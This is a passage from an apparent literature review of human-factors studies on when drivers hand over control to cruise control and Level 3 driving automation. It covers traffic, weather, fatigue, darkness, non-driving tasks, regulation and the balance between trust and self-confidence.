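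Each participant drove the same route six times, through a small town and around a three-lane highway, for about eight minutes each time. They could turn the cruise control on and off whenever they liked. They drove in each of three levels of traffic difficulty twice, once while adding pairs of two-digit numbers aloud and once without.

| Traffic | Share of moving time with cruise control, no arithmetic | Share with arithmetic |
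|---|---|---|
| 37 vehicles | 51.6% | 53.4% |
| 80 vehicles | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| 80 vehicles and three sets of roadworks | 43.3% | 41.7% |

Averaged over the drives with and without arithmetic, the share fell from about 52% in the easiest traffic to about 42% in the hardest, a statistically significant difference. Most of the fall came with the roadworks, although the experiment was too small to show that the roadworks alone made a difference. Doubling the number of vehicles lowered the share by only two or three percentage points.

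The arithmetic is the better test of the relief prediction because it made the driver busier without making the road more dangerous. It raised drivers' average rating of how complicated it was to drive safely from about 3.1 to 4.1 on a seven-point scale. But they used cruise control 48.4% of the time without the arithmetic and 48.3% with it, by this reference's own averaging. Some drivers told the researchers that they had turned it on to help them manage the extra task, but if so, others must have used it less.

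This doesn't rule out drivers seeking relief in Level 3 cars, because cruise control takes over only the pedals, which may be the least tiring part of driving for someone who is adding numbers. In the roadworks zones, the speed limit fell to 70 km/h and drivers had to lower the set speed with buttons on the steering wheel. Pressing the brake pedal did nothing while cruise control was on. A real system would be less awkward, so some of the fall in use there may come from the simulator's controls rather than a general reluctance to hand over control in hard traffic.

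### Why drivers switch cruise control off on real roads

Varotto, Farah and colleagues (2017), in *Resuming manual control or not?*, studied 23 BMW employees driving on a motorway near Munich during peak hours. Their car had adaptive cruise control that worked even in stop-and-go traffic, and the researchers asked them to use it as they saw fit. It controlled the car for 84% of the recorded time. That is high for a busy motorway, though people who have just tried out the cruise control in an experimental car may use it more than they would in everyday driving.

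The researchers looked at times when drivers were following another car with the system on, excluding lane changes. Drivers switched it off 55 times, about once every seven minutes of such driving, and overrode it with the accelerator 106 times, about once every four minutes (both rates are this reference's calculations).

Drivers tended to switch the system off when they were approaching a slower car, expected others to cut in, or were about to leave the motorway. Most overrides, by contrast, came while the car was slowing down, and about half came within seven seconds of the driver switching the system on. In those cases, drivers presumably intervened because they wanted to go faster than the system was driving, not because they saw danger.

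Drivers do take control more often when the risk of a crash is higher. Varotto and colleagues cite a field test of an older kind of cruise control in which researchers grouped the times the car slowed down by itself by how close it came to a crash. Drivers braked to take control in 56% of the near-crashes, 42% of the less serious conflicts and 7% of the low-risk cases. In another field test, between 65% and 70% of the times drivers switched the system off involved only light braking, so most weren't emergencies.

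These results fit the Monash ratings, but they come from a system that requires the driver to intervene. Drivers may therefore be reluctant to use cruise control near hazards partly because they correctly understand that they are responsible, and they might be less reluctant once the car takes responsibility for watching the road.

### Tired and bored drivers

The relief prediction fits the evidence better when the driver is tired. In *Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving* (2012), Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues gave some participants the option of full automation during a monotonous 35-minute drive and had the others drive by hand. People who were tired before the drive were more likely to choose the automation.

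Having the option to use the automation did not reduce the fatigue and stress that the drive caused. In the last five minutes, the automation was unavailable and drivers had to respond to an emergency. Those who had been given the option began to steer later than those who had not. Because the researchers assigned people to the two conditions, this delay is good evidence that the option itself did some harm.

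Neubauer and colleagues also found that using the automation increased distress, especially in people prone to fatigue. That finding is less certain because the drivers chose whether to use the automation. Those who did were already more tired, and tired people may become more distressed on a dull road either way.

Monotony can tire drivers even when they have little to do, an effect called passive fatigue. How soon it sets in is unclear. In *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions*, drivers began to do worse on a signal-response task after about 40 minutes of automated driving. But Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues (2010), in *Simulator Methodologies for Investigating Fatigue and Stress in the Automated Vehicle*, report that even short monotonous drives worsen stress and fatigue, and that letting drivers control the automation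 does not prevent this.

Automation may not cause all of this fatigue, since a long motorway drive is tiring in any car. In *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, people drove on real roads for several weeks with systems that steered and controlled speed. In a careful comparison with manual driving, automation did not seem to cause as much fatigue as earlier research had suggested.

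Fatigue and complex driving conditions can have opposite effects on handovers. A tired driver on an empty road has a reason to hand over and little risk to worry about, but in a busy construction zone the same driver also has a reason not to. The Toronto drives lasted about five minutes, the Monash drives seven and the Liège drives eight, so these experiments could hardly have detected a wish for relief that builds up over an hour. They are better evidence about short trips than about the long, dull journeys on which automation may be most attractive.

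### Three ways darkness could matter

At night it is harder to see, drivers are often sleepier, and some automated systems may not be available. These effects need separate evidence because only poor visibility and sleepiness can change how willing a driver is to hand over control. If a system doesn't work at night, even a willing driver can't hand over.

In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) had 48 people drive through a simulated city by hand and with a Level 2 system, once each at simulated noon and midnight. All sessions took place between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. so that sleepiness would not interfere. Drivers noticed hazards later in the dark and were less likely to react to them, especially when pedestrians approached from the left. When they did react, their response times were similar in light and dark.

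This confirms that darkness makes hazards harder to notice, but it doesn't show whether drivers then choose to use automation more or less. Lee and colleagues required participants to keep the automation on as much as possible, and it switched itself on after ten seconds if they didn't press the button. Poor night vision could plausibly affect the choice either way. A driver who knows she sees badly at night might prefer the car's sensors to her own eyes, or she might worry about having to take over on a dark road, where she will take longer to see what is wrong. Lee and colleagues also cite one study on real roads in which drivers went faster at night, perhaps to stay alert, and another in which they slowed down, presumably for safety.

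Tired drivers were more likely to choose automation in the 2012 experiment, so drivers might hand over more at night simply because they are sleepier. Darkness itself seems to cause little of that sleepiness. Halin and colleagues cite two simulator studies of light and sleepiness, one that found a small effect and a more recent one that found none. The late hour and the time since waking are more likely causes, so a night drive simulated in the afternoon would miss most of the effect. This limits what the Toronto night scenarios can show about driving home at 1 a.m.

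No experiment described here tests the whole sequence, in which driving late makes people sleepy and sleepiness makes them hand over control. Such an experiment would be important because, if sleepiness makes people hand over at night, those most eager to use the system will be among the least able to take control back.

None of these experiments included a system that stops working after dark, so we can't tell from them how much such limits reduce night use. Records from real cars could help, but only if they include when the system was available as well as when drivers used it.

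The evidence here lacks the obvious comparison, which is how much the same drivers use their driver assistance by day and by night. Varotto and colleagues collected their data in late June and early July, with the last sessions between 6 and 8 p.m., when it is still light in Munich. Every drive in the Liège experiment took place in simulated daylight and clear weather. The Monash experiment varied rain and fog but not darkness. The Toronto experiment is the only one of these in which people could choose automation in the dark, and its night effect appeared only when drivers had something else to do.

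A day-and-night comparison on real roads would also need to account for traffic. Roads are emptier at night, and the Monash drivers were most willing to hand over on an open road. If people used automation more at night, they might be responding to the lack of traffic rather than the dark.

### Why the Toronto results look different

The data from the Toronto and Monash experiments conflict much less than the conclusions drawn from them, which were opposite. In Toronto, the odds of a handover were about 31% lower in rain and about 17% lower in heavy traffic. At Monash, the odds of a higher willingness rating were 75% lower in rain and fog, and 56% lower when drivers were following a car. All four effects point towards keeping control, but the Toronto effects are smaller and might be due to chance.

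By this reference's calculation, the two effects of bad weather are about 2.1 standard errors apart, and the two effects of traffic about 1.4. Both figures may be too high because they don't account for repeat drives by the same people in Toronto. The difference between the weather effects is probably real, but the difference between the traffic effects could easily be chance.

The experiments' results may differ because the researchers varied different things. In Toronto, rain, light and traffic were background conditions that lasted for a whole drive. The Monash situations were mostly events that might require a decision within seconds, and the most alarming of these, the oncoming car, lowered willingness the most. Following a car, the Monash situation closest to ordinary heavy traffic, had the mildest effect. Similarly, in Liège, adding vehicles hardly changed the use of cruise control,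 while roadworks seemed to reduce it more. Drivers may care more about a specific problem they can see coming than about how busy the road is.

Weather is harder to explain in this way, because both experiments had rain. The Monash version also had fog, which hides the road ahead. Tomasevic and colleagues suggest that uncertainty, not just difficulty, makes people want to keep control. If that is right, rain with good visibility should matter much less than fog. But rain and fog always came together in their experiment, so it can't show how willing people would have been to hand over control in rain alone.

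The other possible cause is that Monash drivers rated a single moment, while the main Toronto measure was whether people handed over at any point in a drive. Someone who refuses to hand over in heavy rain may do so two minutes later, and that drive would count as a handover in Toronto. The Toronto measure should therefore make the effect of difficult conditions look smaller.

The Liège data allow a partial check because they show both whether drivers used the cruise control and for how much of the drive. Drivers switched it on about three or four times per drive, with no significant difference between levels of traffic. They left it off throughout only six of the 174 drives, none of them in the easiest traffic. In the hardest traffic, they used it in at least 53 of 58 drives. A yes-or-no count would therefore have shown over 90% use at every level, and any difference would have depended on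 a handful of drives. The share of time with it on fell more clearly, so drivers mostly responded to harder traffic by using the automation for less of the trip rather than refusing it altogether.

So the difference in measurement is probably part of the explanation. The Toronto models of time spent in automation can't confirm this because they leave out weather and traffic.

Experience with automation seems a less likely cause. Most Monash participants were new to Level 3 driving, whereas in Toronto people who said they were familiar with automated vehicles made 139 of the 172 drives. But the familiar and unfamiliar drivers in Toronto handed over control equally often, in about 76% of their drives. Familiarity in that survey may have meant only having heard or read about such cars, so practice with them might still make a difference.

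An experiment could separate the two main explanations by having the same people rate their willingness to hand over control while a drive is paused and also switch freely during whole drives, under the same conditions, including rain without fog. If ratings fell sharply in the rain but the number of drives with a handover stayed the same, the choice of measure would explain most of the difference. If both barely changed, fog would be the more likely explanation. Tomasevic and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they were already studying which mode people actually choose in a simulator.

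## How strongly do non-driving tasks draw drivers to automation?

*Drivers' Ability to Engage in a Non-Driving Related Task* (Klingegård, Andersson and colleagues, 2020) notes that many carmakers present free time as one of the main benefits of automated driving. If drivers value that time, they should hand over control more readily when they have something else to do. Drivers in Toronto did so, though mostly at night.

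Most studies of people reading or using their phones in Level 3 cars test whether handing over control leads drivers to do other things, though they seem to support the idea that wanting to do other things leads drivers to hand over control. Drivers may turn to other things simply because handing over leaves them with nothing to do. On video, someone who hands over because the traffic is dull and picks up a phone out of boredom a minute later looks much the same as someone who hands over to answer a message.

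To find out whether a task makes people hand over control, researchers have to give the task to some drivers and not to others, then let all of them choose who drives. Ansar and colleagues did this in Toronto with a newspaper and a game, and Halin and colleagues did it in Liège with mental arithmetic. Klingegård and colleagues cite simulator studies that tested the reverse, whether automation makes people take up other tasks, by varying the level of automation. Drivers in those studies were more likely to do other things as the level rose.

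In most studies of non-driving tasks in Level 3 cars, researchers put every participant in an automated car and record what they do there. This shows what drivers would use the time for, but not how many of them would have kept driving if they'd had nothing else to do.

### What people say they would do

Surveys often give people a list of activities to choose from. In her Technical University of Munich thesis, *Non-driving related tasks in the context of Level 3 driving automation*, Shi (2024) objects that the answers then partly reflect what the researchers expected. She also doubts that researchers can learn much about Level 3 by watching people on public transport, since a bus passenger never has to be ready to take the wheel.

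In *Non-Driving-Related Tasks During Level 3 Automated Driving Phases*, Shi and Frey (2021) had participants sit at the wheel of a van on German motorways and press a button to hand over control. A second driver hidden in the back then drove, while the participants believed the van was driving itself. After the ride, each participant named three to five things they would do if their own car had the system. Reading came up most often, followed by using a smartphone and then eating or drinking, which about 15% mentioned.

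In a second experiment, the researchers asked participants to bring whatever they wanted to do and filmed them in the same van on a test track. Phone use (apart from calls) and reading again ranked highest, this time by how long people spent on them. Eating and drinking took up less than 1% of activity time. Looking out of the window made up 39% of the separate activities filmed but only 6% of the time, so people looked out often but briefly.

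The two methods give similar results for phones and reading, which is reassuring because they have different weaknesses. A short test drive can miss things that people do rarely, and a list of intentions can't show how long people would spend on each activity. But neither method measures what makes people hand over control. Many drivers already drink coffee at the wheel, so someone who lists it as a Level 3 activity may not need Level 3 for it. A test track also lacks the ordinary traffic that might make people look up from their phones for longer.

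### What drivers do over a week of commutes

People may behave differently once the novelty of an automated car wears off. In *How will drivers interact with vehicles of the future?* (Burnett, Large and Salanitri, 2019), a study for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, 49 people made the same simulated commute on five consecutive days. They were aged 21 to 64, averaging 32, and most were staff or postgraduates at the University of Nottingham. Each trip took about 30 minutes, and Level 3 automation was available for roughly 20 of those minutes, on a dual carriageway. Drivers switched it on with a voice command. They could delay handing over, take control back early or never use the system.

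The researchers asked the drivers beforehand to think about what they would like to do on such a journey and to bring what they needed. They set no limits on what that could be. The numbers below are the drivers, out of 49, who did each thing:

| Activity | Monday | Wednesday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a smartphone | 40 | 41 | 40 |
| Read a book, magazine or papers | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| Slept | 0 | 1 | 2 |

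A few others used laptops or tablets, and some drivers did more than one thing. Their choice of activities hardly changed over the week, but they became more absorbed in them. On Monday drivers spent almost 70% of the automated time looking at what they were doing, and by Friday more than 80%. The share spent looking at the road fell from about a third to less than a fifth.

Drivers handed over control about eight seconds after the system became available, on average, though some waited a minute or so. They may have been eager to get to their phones, curious about the automation, or convinced that researchers who had asked them to bring a book wanted to see them read it. Burnett and colleagues treat quick handovers as a sign of trust, which is also possible. A second group making the same commutes with nothing to do would have helped to separate these explanations, because any difference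 between the groups' handovers would have measured the pull of the tasks.

The week-long Nottingham study is better evidence that automation leads to other activities, and that this effect grows with practice. Practice might also strengthen the motive to hand over, if drivers learn that the motorway part of the commute is a good time to answer messages. Handover times shortened slightly during the week, but the change could be due to chance. Drivers who already hand over after eight seconds can't get much faster, so handover times were unlikely to show a growing motive.

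The time that automation frees up is only valuable if people can use it. Klingegård and colleagues tested this on a public motorway in Gothenburg with ten employees of Volvo Cars and the research institute RISE, who each took part twice, about a week apart. A hidden driver again simulated the automation. During one stretch, participants spent three minutes on a tablet task, with seven seconds each time to tap the rotated copy of a shape instead of its mirror image. They were as fast and accurate in the car as in an office, and were surprised at how easily they could stop thinking about driving.

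That result probably describes the best case. The researchers assigned the task, and a study of only ten people could easily have missed a small drop in performance. They also told participants that Volvo was responsible for safety during this stretch, which they described as Level 4. A Level 3 driver has to stay ready to take over, which might be distracting and may be one reason the Dutch driving assessors kept watching the traffic.

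### Why reading may matter more than arithmetic

Drivers have the strongest reason to hand over control when they want to do a task that they can't do while driving. Shi describes a theory by the psychologist Christopher Wickens that two tasks interfere when they draw on the same mental resources. Reading competes with driving for the eyes, and typing a message competes for the eyes and at least one hand. A Level 3 car frees the eyes and hands when it takes over. Mental arithmetic needs neither, so a driver can do it with or without automation. Automation still reduces how much the driver has to think about driving, but driving on an easy road may not take much thought.

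This would explain why arithmetic didn't change how much the Liège drivers used cruise control. But cruise control still leaves the driver steering and watching the road, so it would have helped little with reading either. We therefore can't tell from the Liège result whether the type of task or the type of automation was responsible. Giving the same people arithmetic on some Level 3 drives and a magazine on others would settle this. If the explanation based on eyes and hands is right, only the magazine should make them hand over control much more often.

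The same reasoning suggests that music, podcasts and hands-free calls are weak motives for using automation. Phone use is harder to classify because people use phones to listen to music, watch videos or type. Burnett and colleagues recorded only which device people used, to protect their privacy. One of their pictures shows a driver listening to music on a phone while watching the road, which counts as smartphone use even though he could have done the same thing while driving.

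The explanation also depends on drivers putting the phone down when they drive by hand. Klingegård and colleagues note that many studies have found drivers doing other tasks in ordinary cars and adjusting them to the traffic. They cite one on-road study in which people did such tasks mainly at low speed. The first Level 3 systems work in traffic jams, where a driver who already reads messages gains less from handing over control than one who doesn't.

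### How large the pull is

The Toronto experiment provides the only direct estimate in this report of how much a visual task increases handovers to Level 3 automation. By this report's calculation, the odds of a handover were about 4.9 with a task and 2 without one, a ratio of about 2.4. The table compares this ratio with two effects from the Monash ratings.

| Factor | Measure | Multiplies the odds by (95% interval) |
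|---|---|---|
| Newspaper or game, Toronto | Handover at any point in the drive | 2.4 (1.2 to 5.0) |
| Following a car closely, Monash | Willingness rating | 0.44 (0.26 to 0.74) |
| Rain and fog, Monash | Willingness rating | 0.25 (0.13 to 0.47) |

A car close ahead multiplied the odds by 0.44, which is the same as dividing them by about 2.3, so it lowered them by roughly as much as the task raised them. Rain and fog had a larger effect than either. The numbers are only loosely comparable, because some come from button presses and others from ratings. If they were directly comparable, a driver in a traffic jam with a phone to look at would be about as willing to hand over control as one with no phone on an empty road. The Toronto interval is also somewhat too narrow because of the repeat drives.

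Having a task raised the handover rate from 67% to 83%, so about four in five of the handovers by drivers with a task would probably have happened without one. This may not hold for owners of Level 3 cars. Many of the Toronto drivers with nothing to do were presumably trying out a new technology, and once the novelty wears off, a larger share of handovers might depend on having a task.

The effects look smaller when researchers measure the time spent in automation instead. The Toronto task increased the share of the trip spent in automation by about six percentage points, which could be chance, and the Liège arithmetic task did not increase it. Once drivers had decided to hand over control, a task may have had little influence on how long they let the car drive, although five-minute trips leave little room for a difference.

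### What the rules allow

UN Regulation No. 157 sets requirements for the car and does not list the tasks its driver may do, so it affects those tasks only indirectly. The car must check that the driver is available, which makes sleeping difficult, and must stop films and games on its own screens when it signals the driver to take over. It cannot do the same for a paperback or a phone in the driver's hand.

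Under section 1b of Germany's Road Traffic Act, as Shi explains it, drivers may turn to other activities while the system drives, provided that they stay receptive in much the same sense as SAE International uses the word. Closing their eyes for a long time would probably breach this general duty. Carmakers set the details by defining each system's intended use, including which activities it permits, so drivers of different cars in the same traffic jam might have different permissions.

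In September 2022 the UN's Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety adopted a resolution on when drivers might do other things while an automated system is in control, according to CLEPA's *United Nations Automated Vehicles group adopts new road traffic rules*. It is meant as a reference for countries, manufacturers and drivers. In Britain, *Other activities during conditional automation* (2021), a review by the transport research organisation TRL, covered the tasks drivers were likely to do and their effects on takeovers and fatigue. The Department for Transport study later concluded that drivers might do some activities safely, but that many can slow the return to manual driving, especially when the road ahead is complicated.

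A ban on all other tasks would remove much of the benefit of Level 3, because Level 2 systems already offer most of the freedom from steering and braking. If the ban removed all of the Toronto effect, drivers with something to do would hand over control about one-fifth less often. A ban on handheld phones alone could have almost as large an effect, because more than 80% of the Nottingham drivers used one, though some would switch to a book or the car's screen.

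The strength of this motive depends on how much the rules for automation differ from those for driving by hand. Where drivers may use a phone in a Level 3 car during automation but not while driving themselves, automation gives them a lawful way to do it. It offers no such advantage if both sets of rules are equally strict or if drivers ignore them both. Burnett and colleagues set no restrictions on non-driving tasks in their study, partly because drivers might do them whether or not the law allowed it.

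A ban on non-driving tasks could also make drivers who still hand over control drowsy. Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Non-driving related tasks’ effects on takeover and manual driving behavior*, cite studies in which people who did nothing during automated driving became more tired, and more likely to fall asleep, than people with something to do. Dull tasks don't help much, so permitted tasks would need to be interesting enough to keep drivers awake.

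### What a task costs at takeover

The tasks that benefit most from automation are often the ones that make it harder to take control back. Shi summarises two earlier meta-analyses, both of which found that people take over more slowly after a handheld or visual task. Shi and Bengler's meta-analysis, *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities’ Characteristics on Takeover Performance* (2022), found large delays when drivers first had to put something away or had been doing a task instead of monitoring the drive, and medium delays after visual tasks.

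Shi raises a good objection to the usual interpretation of the result about visual tasks. In most of these experiments, the comparison group had a task that left their eyes free, such as listening to sentences, so they could watch the road. They may have responded faster because they already knew what was ahead. If so, an audiobook is safer than a film only when the listener watches the road, and a rule based on whether a task is visual would not account for this.

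Shi and Bengler's test-track experiment also casts doubt on simple rules. After about 15 minutes of each activity, people took longer to take over driving if they had been watching a documentary, or reading a text and typing a summary, than if they had been playing Tetris. The researchers' explanation is that people switch more easily between similar tasks, and Tetris resembles driving because both involve watching where things are and moving them. A regulator who assumed that games absorb people more than films do would have ranked Tetris and the documentary in the wrong order.

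Non-driving tasks can affect how well people take over as well as how quickly. In the Department for Transport study, people put a magazine down easily and took over at a consistent speed. With phone tasks, they sometimes took over quickly but kept using the phone, which is dangerous. In the Nottingham study, drivers had a minute's warning at the end of the dual carriageway, but on Monday they still drifted an average of about two metres to the left, into the next lane. They improved during the week. All the drivers had been free to do other things, so we can't tell how much of the drifting came from the tasks and how much from sitting through 20 minutes of automation.

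Drivers show little sign of taking these drawbacks into account when they hand over control. On the Thursday of the Nottingham study, thick fog forced participants to take over with ten seconds' notice. They seem to have remembered it, because on Friday they rated the trip as more demanding than they had on the first three days. But they handed over just as quickly and paid less attention to the road than earlier in the week. Klingegård and colleagues cite a simulator study in which people turned down a task shortly before a takeover but kept going if they had already started. Drivers may therefore think about the takeover when it is close, but much less when they press the button at the start of a jam.

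The Nottingham drivers may also have considered the drawbacks of taking over and found them small. Their steering was steadiest after the emergency, nobody could get hurt, and the fog had made them drive by hand for only eight to ten minutes. To test whether drivers consider these drawbacks at all, researchers could tell some of them before each trip how soon the next takeover is likely to come. If those who expect it within two minutes give the car control as often as those who expect 20 minutes of free time, the drawbacks of taking over are probably not part of the decision.

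## Do trust and self-confidence decide who does the driving?

Drivers may want to hand over control so they can use their phones, but they also need some belief that the car will drive well. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is an attitude and a handover is an action, so one can occur without the other. A driver may trust the car completely but keep driving because her exit is two minutes away and handing over isn't worth the effort. Another may doubt the car but hand over control anyway because he has to answer his boss.

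Drivers may also compare the car with themselves. Someone who thinks that the car drives fairly well but that she drives better has a reason to keep control that a question about trust alone would not reveal.

### The rule from a pasteurisation plant

The best-known research comparing trust with self-confidence used a simulated pasteurisation plant, not cars. John Lee, a doctoral student of Neville Moray at the University of Illinois, ran four experiments in which people could control the plant by hand or leave the work to three automatic controllers. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, tracked how much the operators trusted the controllers, how confident they were in their own manual skill, and how much they used the automation.

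Lee's model combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's general bias for or against automation. It accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in use of the three controllers, and it also worked in another experiment with different faults. Lee and Moray published this research in 1992 and 1994.

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, summarises the result as a rule: people use automation less when their confidence in doing the task themselves exceeds their trust in the system, and more when the reverse is true. A simplified version, written as a logit model, is

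ln(odds of a handover) = b + k(T − C)

T is the driver's trust in the car and C is their confidence in their own driving, both on the same scale. The number k sets how much the difference between T and C matters, and b covers everything else, such as a general liking for automation or a message waiting on the phone.

Suppose Mara and Tom both rate their trust in the car 6 out of 10, but Mara rates her own driving 4 and Tom rates his 8. The table uses an arbitrary k of 0.6 and a b of zero, except in the last row, where a task multiplies the odds by 2.4, as it did in Toronto.

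| Driver and situation | Trust | Self-confidence | Difference | Chance of a handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara, by day | 6 | 4 | +2 | 77% |
| Tom, by day | 6 | 8 | −2 | 23% |
| Tom, at night, when he sees badly | 6 | 5 | +1 | 65% |
| Tom, by day, with a message to answer | 6 | 8 | −2 | 42% |

Mara and Tom would answer a survey about trust identically, yet she hands over about three times as often. Tom changes his behaviour at night although his opinion of the car stays the same. If darkness lowered his trust in the car by three points as well, his behaviour would not change. Under this rule, difficult conditions lead to handovers only when drivers come to doubt themselves more than they doubt the car. The Monash drivers were less willing to hand over in every harder situation. They may have doubted the car more, but they reported how safe each situation felt, not how well they or the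 car would handle it.

There are two reasons to be cautious about Lee's percentages. The model includes the operators' biases, so some of its success comes from some people simply using automation more than others. The operators were also learning to run an unfamiliar plant, so their self-confidence could easily change from one trial to the next, whereas most drivers have had years to form an opinion of their own driving.

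### Why trust alone predicts so little

If people weigh their trust in automation against their confidence in themselves, trust alone should be a poor guide to who uses it. Patton averaged the published correlations between trust and use and got 0.15, which means that trust explained only about 2% of the differences in use. The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest came from an experiment with six people by Muir and Moray, who found a correlation of −0.16 in another experiment.

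Patton's list includes three correlations from Lee and Moray's 1992 study of 18 operators, all slightly negative. This is odd, because the same line of research produced the rule. The correlations may be negative because they compare different people, whereas Lee's model follows the same people over time. An operator who trusts the automatic controllers more than her colleague does may also be more confident in her own skill, and so use them no more than he does. But when a fault lowers her trust, she may still switch to manual control. With only 18 people, chance could also have turned a modest positive correlation into a negative one.

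Patton then ran three experiments. In a simulated warehouse, people used the automation more when they trusted it more and had less confidence in themselves. Making the task harder did not change how much they used it, but it didn't lower their self-confidence either, which is consistent with the rule. In another experiment, people had to spot hostile ships, and their use of the automation differed only between the easiest and hardest of four difficulty levels. In the last experiment, which used the same task, use depended on how demanding people felt the work was and on changes in the difference between their trust and self-confidence. Nobody was driving in these experiments, but they suggest that researchers may miss an effect of workload when they make a task only slightly harder.

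Drivers can also misjudge their own skill. Patton cites a 1995 study by Riley in which people's confidence influenced their use of automation but did not match their skill. Their manual accuracy did not correlate with how much they used the automation. She also cites research showing that people tend to be overconfident, especially in difficult tasks. Drivers who overrate themselves might therefore keep control in situations where the car would do better.

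### Trust, risk and workload during a drive

Researchers at Purdue University have tracked drivers' trust, perceived risk and workload in a simulated Level 3 car. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026) used data from 20 drivers aged 19 to 33, who could switch the automation on and off during one drive past construction zones. It builds on *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, the study of 16 drivers in which trust and perceived risk seemed to matter more than workload.

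The new sample probably includes those 16 drivers. Both papers use the same design, and the three drivers the new paper excludes for never switching in the first part of the drive have the same participant numbers as three whose behaviour the earlier model could not link to any state. The papers are therefore better read as two analyses of mostly the same people than as independent studies. The new analysis also excludes two drivers who crashed, which leaves 15.

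The earlier paper gives a simple equation for how a state such as trust changes from one second to the next:

T(next second) = a × T(now) + b × d + c

Here d is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere, b is the zone's effect, and c is a slow drift. The number a measures how long a change lasts. If a is 0.99, half of a drop in trust remains after about 69 seconds, and if a is 0.95, after about 14 seconds. These values are illustrations, not the researchers' estimates. For the typical driver, perceived risk changed fastest and trust slowest. A construction zone could therefore make a driver take control because she suddenly senses danger, even if her trust in the car barely changes, and she might hand control back soon after the zone.

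The 2026 paper uses a decision tree to find which states mattered to each person. The tree looks for the cut-offs that best separate times with the automation on from times with it off. Participant 01 was more likely to use the automation when perceived risk was below 0.3 and trust was above 0.65, on scales from 0 to 1. In the earlier analysis, trust and workload mattered for Participant 01 but risk did not, and no other driver was affected by workload. If this is the same person, the explanation for their choices depends on the method of analysis. The earlier model also assumed that either high trust or low risk would be enough for a driver to use the automation, whereas the tree for Participant 01 requires both.

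The models predict some drivers well and others badly. For seven drivers whom the earlier model fitted well, the researchers estimated it on the first half of the drive and tested it on the second. It was right about whether the automation was on more than 80% of the time for four of them, but only 41% and 36% for two others, both worse than chance. The 2026 method predicted use up to a minute ahead, with an average score at that distance of 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But it also used whether the driver had been using the automation in the previous seconds, so this result does not show that trust and risk caused the choice.

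Neither Purdue model includes self-confidence, although the thresholds may reflect it. Under Lee's rule, a driver hands over control when her trust in the car exceeds her confidence in her own driving, so her trust threshold should roughly equal that confidence. Before the drive, the researchers asked participants how capable they felt as drivers. Checking whether more confident participants had higher thresholds would directly test the rule in a Level 3 car, but neither paper reports this check.

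Two features of the experiment also limit what it can show about Level 3. The researchers told participants to pay attention and always be ready to take control, which is closer to what a Level 2 driver must do. They also asked about the current risk of an accident, but not whether it would be lower if the other driver, human or machine, were in control.

Perceived risk may also affect drivers' choices by changing how much they trust the system. In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, an online survey of people who use such cars, those who felt safer trusted the system more, and those who trusted it more used it more. Feeling safe was not directly linked to use. This seems to conflict with the Purdue models, in which risk can change drivers' choices without changing their trust. However, the survey asked for general opinions, while the simulator recorded what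 drivers did at particular moments. Feeling generally safe could build a driver's trust over months, and the same driver could still grab the wheel when a lorry swerves ahead.

### Does use grow with experience?

Most of the experiments covered so far recorded people's first drives with a Level 3 system. In *Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur* (Metz, Wörle and colleagues, 2020), 30 drivers used a simulated motorway system in six sessions. They could switch it on and off as they liked and choose their own side tasks. Their ratings of trust and safety and the time they spent on side tasks rose between the first and fourth sessions.

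*Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur* reports that as drivers got used to the system, they also felt less need to monitor it, looked at the road less, and took up more tasks that needed both hands. Its main conclusions are about what drivers did while the car was driving, not how often they let it drive. The Nottingham commuters likewise became more absorbed in other activities over their five days.

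Metz, Wörle and colleagues (2021) extended the six-session design to 61 drivers to study behavioural adaptation, meaning how people change as they get used to a system. *L3/L4 long-term study about user experiences*, a report from the European project L3Pilot, covers three studies of repeated use, one in a simulator, one in a car with a hidden human driver, and one in test cars on real roads. Overall, drivers got used to the system, gained trust in it and rated it well. The same result appeared outside the simulator, so it probably isn't just due to people getting comfortable with a headset or a screen.

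Some evidence suggests that the amount of use changes too, but it comes from adaptive cruise control. In *Use of adaptive cruise control functions on motorways and urban roads*, 15 people drove the same route nine times, and the share of driving they did with the system on changed significantly with experience. Cruise control gives the driver no free time, so people have to learn where it is useful. A Level 3 system on a motorway has a more obvious benefit, which may be why people use it so readily from the first day.

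Prior practice by hand could also matter, but the evidence conflicts. Patton cites a study from 2000 in which operators who did a task by hand first were more confident in themselves than those who started with automation, which should make them use automation less. But in a 2003 study she also cites, trust was lower relative to self-confidence among people who began with the automation. Nearly every driver of a Level 3 car has driven by hand for years, so the 2000 result would predict some initial reluctance. The Nottingham commuters showed none and handed over control within seconds.

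### Familiarity in Toronto

Ansar and colleagues recorded two kinds of familiarity: whether people had handed over control before and whether they said they were familiar with automated vehicles. The intervals in the table are this report's own calculations.

| Type of familiarity | Handover rate with it | Handover rate without it | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had handed over before | 79.1% of 86 drives | 72.1% of 86 drives | +7 points (−6 to +20) |
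| Familiar with automated vehicles | 75.5% of 139 drives | 75.8% of 33 drives | 0 points (−17 to +16) |

Drivers who have handed over control before may be more likely to do it again, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Even a real difference would not show that the earlier handover taught them anything, because people who like automation are more likely both to have used it before and to use it again. Ansar and colleagues do not say whether the earlier handovers took place during the experiment or before it. Their simplest model includes past handovers only in combination with a college education, and at most 32 drives can belong to that category.

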